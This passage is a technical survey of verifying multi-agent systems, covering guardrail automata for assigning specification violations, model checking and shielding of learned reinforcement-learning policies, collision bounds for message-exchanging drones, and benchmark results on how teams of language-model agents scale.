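| Characterizing behaviour | Which traces can robot 2's allowed strategies produce? | Those in which the door opens again and again |
| Checking a global property | Does robot 1 get through, whichever allowed strategies the robots choose? | Yes |
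| Assigning a violation | When has robot 1 broken its specification? | As soon as it enters while the door is closed |

The global check can find a problem even if every agent follows its own specification. Suppose robot 2 only has to open the door once, but robot 1 still assumes that the door will open again and again. Robot 1 may then wait for a second opening that never comes. The algorithm can run this check by adding an imaginary agent that controls nothing. This agent's goal is the global property, and it assumes that the others all follow their specifications. Its only strategy is to do nothing, which succeeds exactly when the property always holds.

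To assign violations to agents, the algorithm builds a "guardrail" automaton for each agent. The automaton reads the history round by round and raises an alarm when none of the agent's allowed strategies could have produced it. The agent's latest move is then the violation, because an allowed strategy could still have produced the history before that round.

A guardrail detects only violations that become certain after finitely many rounds. If robot 2 keeps the door closed for a thousand rounds, the guardrail raises no alarm, because the robot could still open the door again and again afterwards. If the specification instead required an opening at least once every ten rounds, the guardrail would raise an alarm in the tenth consecutive closed round.

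All four tasks are 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTL synthesis, so nested assumptions do not put them in a harder class. But the proof assumes a fixed number of agents, so it does not show how running time grows as agents are added.

The framework excludes circular definitions, in which each agent's allowed strategies depend on the other's. Suppose neither of two agents can achieve its goal alone. If each assumes the other might do anything, neither has an allowed strategy. But if each then assumes the other has no allowed strategy, every strategy is allowed again, so repeating the calculation alternates between these two results forever. Even when a stable solution exists, there may be several, and the agents then have to choose one, which is the same problem they face with multiple Nash equilibria.

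### Checking a learned policy

An engineer who can run an agent's program can check it without understanding how it works. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that takes what the agent observes and returns an action.

Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, check teams of such agents as follows:

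1. Begin with the starting state and give each network its observation.
2. Combine the networks' answers into one joint action.
3. Add every state that this action could lead to, with its probability.
4. Repeat for each new state until there are no more.
5. Use a probabilistic model checker to compute the chance that something good or bad happens.

Once every policy is fixed, each state has only one joint action, so the system becomes a Markov chain in which chance alone determines the next state. This chain is often much smaller than the original system because it leaves out everything the team would never do. In one test with four machines in a factory, the full model had about 10 million states and 2 billion transitions, and an ordinary model checker ran out of memory. With the policies fixed, there were fewer than 12,000 states. The check took over two hours and showed that the team finished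 all its jobs with a probability of only 58%.

Gross and colleagues also changed each agent's observations slightly, in the direction most likely to mislead its network. In the factory, this raised the chance of running out of money from 0.4% to 10%. Denoisers, which are networks trained to remove such changes, brought it back to 0.4%. But with three agents in the dining philosophers problem, the attack raised the chance that the task ended in failure from 0 to 1, and the denoisers did not help. With denoisers, the chance of failure was 1 even without an attack. These results cover one method of attack, so a different change of the same size might do more damage.

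In the dining philosophers problem, agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both neighbouring forks to eat. The method handled 18 agents, but with 19 the model was too large to load. For each state, the program had to go through 2^N joint actions for N agents, even though the policies chose only one.

Teams are easier to check if only one agent acts at a time. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025) reports checks on more than 100 learned agents, while ordinary model checking ran out of memory at 24. However, the time to build each state still grew exponentially with the number of agents.

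### Drones that exchange messages

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, study drones that search for three targets on a 20 by 20 grid and send each other messages. They replace each drone's network with a simpler model, a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests) trained to imitate it. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.

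They then simulate the other drones' behaviour to estimate the chance of a collision for each pair of drones, and add up these estimates. The probability of at least one collision is at most this sum. The limit was 1%.

| Drones | Pairs | Summed collision probability | Time for the full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 0.3% | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 21 | 0.41% | 3 hours 46 minutes |
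| 10 | 45 | About 1.35%, projected | Not tested |

With ten drones, the sum would exceed the limit even if the team were safe, because it counts some collisions more than once. Adding drones can therefore make this proof method fail without making the team unsafe.

The five-drone team met 16 of its 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. It was also required to capture all three targets within 200 steps at least half the time, but its estimated success rate was 43.8%.

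These figures are estimates, not guarantees. A tree that disagrees with its network on 2.1% of actions could in theory behave completely differently over 200 steps, and Farooq and Iqbal's worst-case formula gives a useless limit above 100%. Farooq and Iqbal relied instead on 10,000 simulated runs of the original networks, which gave a collision rate of 0.2% for five drones. They calculated that errors in the pairwise estimates could add up to 1.68 percentage points for seven drones and wrote that the total would stay below 1%, but 0.41% plus 1.68 points is 2.09%.

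*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) still lists multi-agent systems as an open challenge. The most mature tools check one decision at a time, such as whether a network would ever drive forward with an obstacle directly ahead. This can miss dangers that build up over many steps. It is also unclear when checking each agent in a team separately is enough. For example, either of the two robots beside the only gap on a ring could safely step into it alone, but both could not do so at once.

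### Overriding unsafe actions

A shield is a filter between an agent's policy and its environment. According to *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), it blocks unsafe actions during and after learning. One way to build a shield is to solve the safety game in advance and keep every safe action. If the policy picks any other action, the shield replaces it with a safe one. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the policy, so nobody has to inspect the policy.

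But a shield needs a correct model of the world. It also works only if a safe strategy exists, so it could not protect four robbers on the 3 by 3 grid under the must-move rule.

A central shield for a team checks the joint action. If the agents cannot communicate while acting, each needs its own shield. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method for splitting a central shield. It starts with one safe joint action and allows an agent another action only if every resulting combination is still safe. This preserves safety but excludes some safe joint actions.

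The loss can grow with the number of robots. Suppose k robots stand on the leaves of a star with an empty centre, and each can wait or step to the centre. A joint action is safe if at most one robot steps, so there are k + 1 safe joint actions. Separate shields can give only one particular robot permission to step, because two robots with permission might both use it. They therefore allow only two joint actions however many robots there are, while a central shield allows all k + 1, which is four for three robots and 11 for ten.

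The contract-based method reduces this problem by having the agents learn to choose among several arrangements that have already been proved safe. Marzari and colleagues note that shields like these have mostly been tested on small problems with a limited set of states and actions.

### Measuring teams of language-model agents

Agents built on language models communicate in ordinary text and often work on tasks with no complete formal model, so researchers usually measure how often a team succeeds.

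Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time, the average success rate rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a team with a coordinator. On crafting tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, the rate fell from 56.8% for one agent to 17.0% for a team that did not communicate. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was close to zero.

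Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains from a coordinated team shrank after five. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, from about 7 for one agent to a projected 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, each agent in a large team can therefore reason less, which may partly explain the decline.

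One study concludes that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule matched 94% of the cases on two of the study's task sets. However, the term for this effect in the study's statistical model was no longer significant after correction for testing many effects at once.

Larger teams also did worse in other tests. In *AgentsNet* (2025), agents on a graph had to solve problems such as choosing a leader by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Success fell steadily as the network grew from 20 agents to 100, and was close to zero at 100. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that performance on 46 programming tasks fell steadily as the number of cooperating agents rose from two to four. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), going from one agent to eight reduced one model's accuracy on logical reasoning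 by 27.45%.

Whether adding agents helps can depend on what researchers measure. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks in total when the team doubled from 10 agents to 20, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found no reliable difference between groups of three and five on a logic puzzle. Their average final scores were 0.789 and 0.798, respectively.

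Extra agents may add little if they all make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a formula that uses a small trial to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. For some teams, this number has a fixed limit, no matter how many agents are added.

Communication can also make a team perform much better than the same number of agents working separately. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), agents had to work out the rules of unfamiliar video games. On one game, at least one of three isolated agents succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 90% for three agents that shared their findings. Across all the games, communicating teams of three and five solved more than three times as many as isolated groups of the same size.

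### Low scores and impossibility

None of these declines proves that a larger team has no winning strategy, because the tests only measured what particular models did with particular instructions, and a proof would have to cover every strategy they could have used. If seven of eight agents can stay silent without affecting the eighth, the team can do at least as well as that agent alone. This argument fails if the silent agents use up a shared budget, or if the task requires every agent to contribute.

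*DPBench* (2026) illustrates the difference with language models on the dining philosophers problem. When five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents chose at the same time without communicating, 90% of runs ended in deadlock, with every agent holding one fork and waiting for another. With ten agents, only 10% of runs did.

Yet a simple strategy prevents deadlock for any number of agents. The forks are numbered, and each agent picks up the lower-numbered of its two forks first, then waits for the other. In a deadlock, every agent would hold one fork and wait for a higher-numbered one. But the agent holding the highest-numbered fork would have no higher one to wait for, so a deadlock is impossible. The 90% failure rate therefore came from how the agents played. By contrast, two robbers on the ring of four lose under the three movement rules however well they play.
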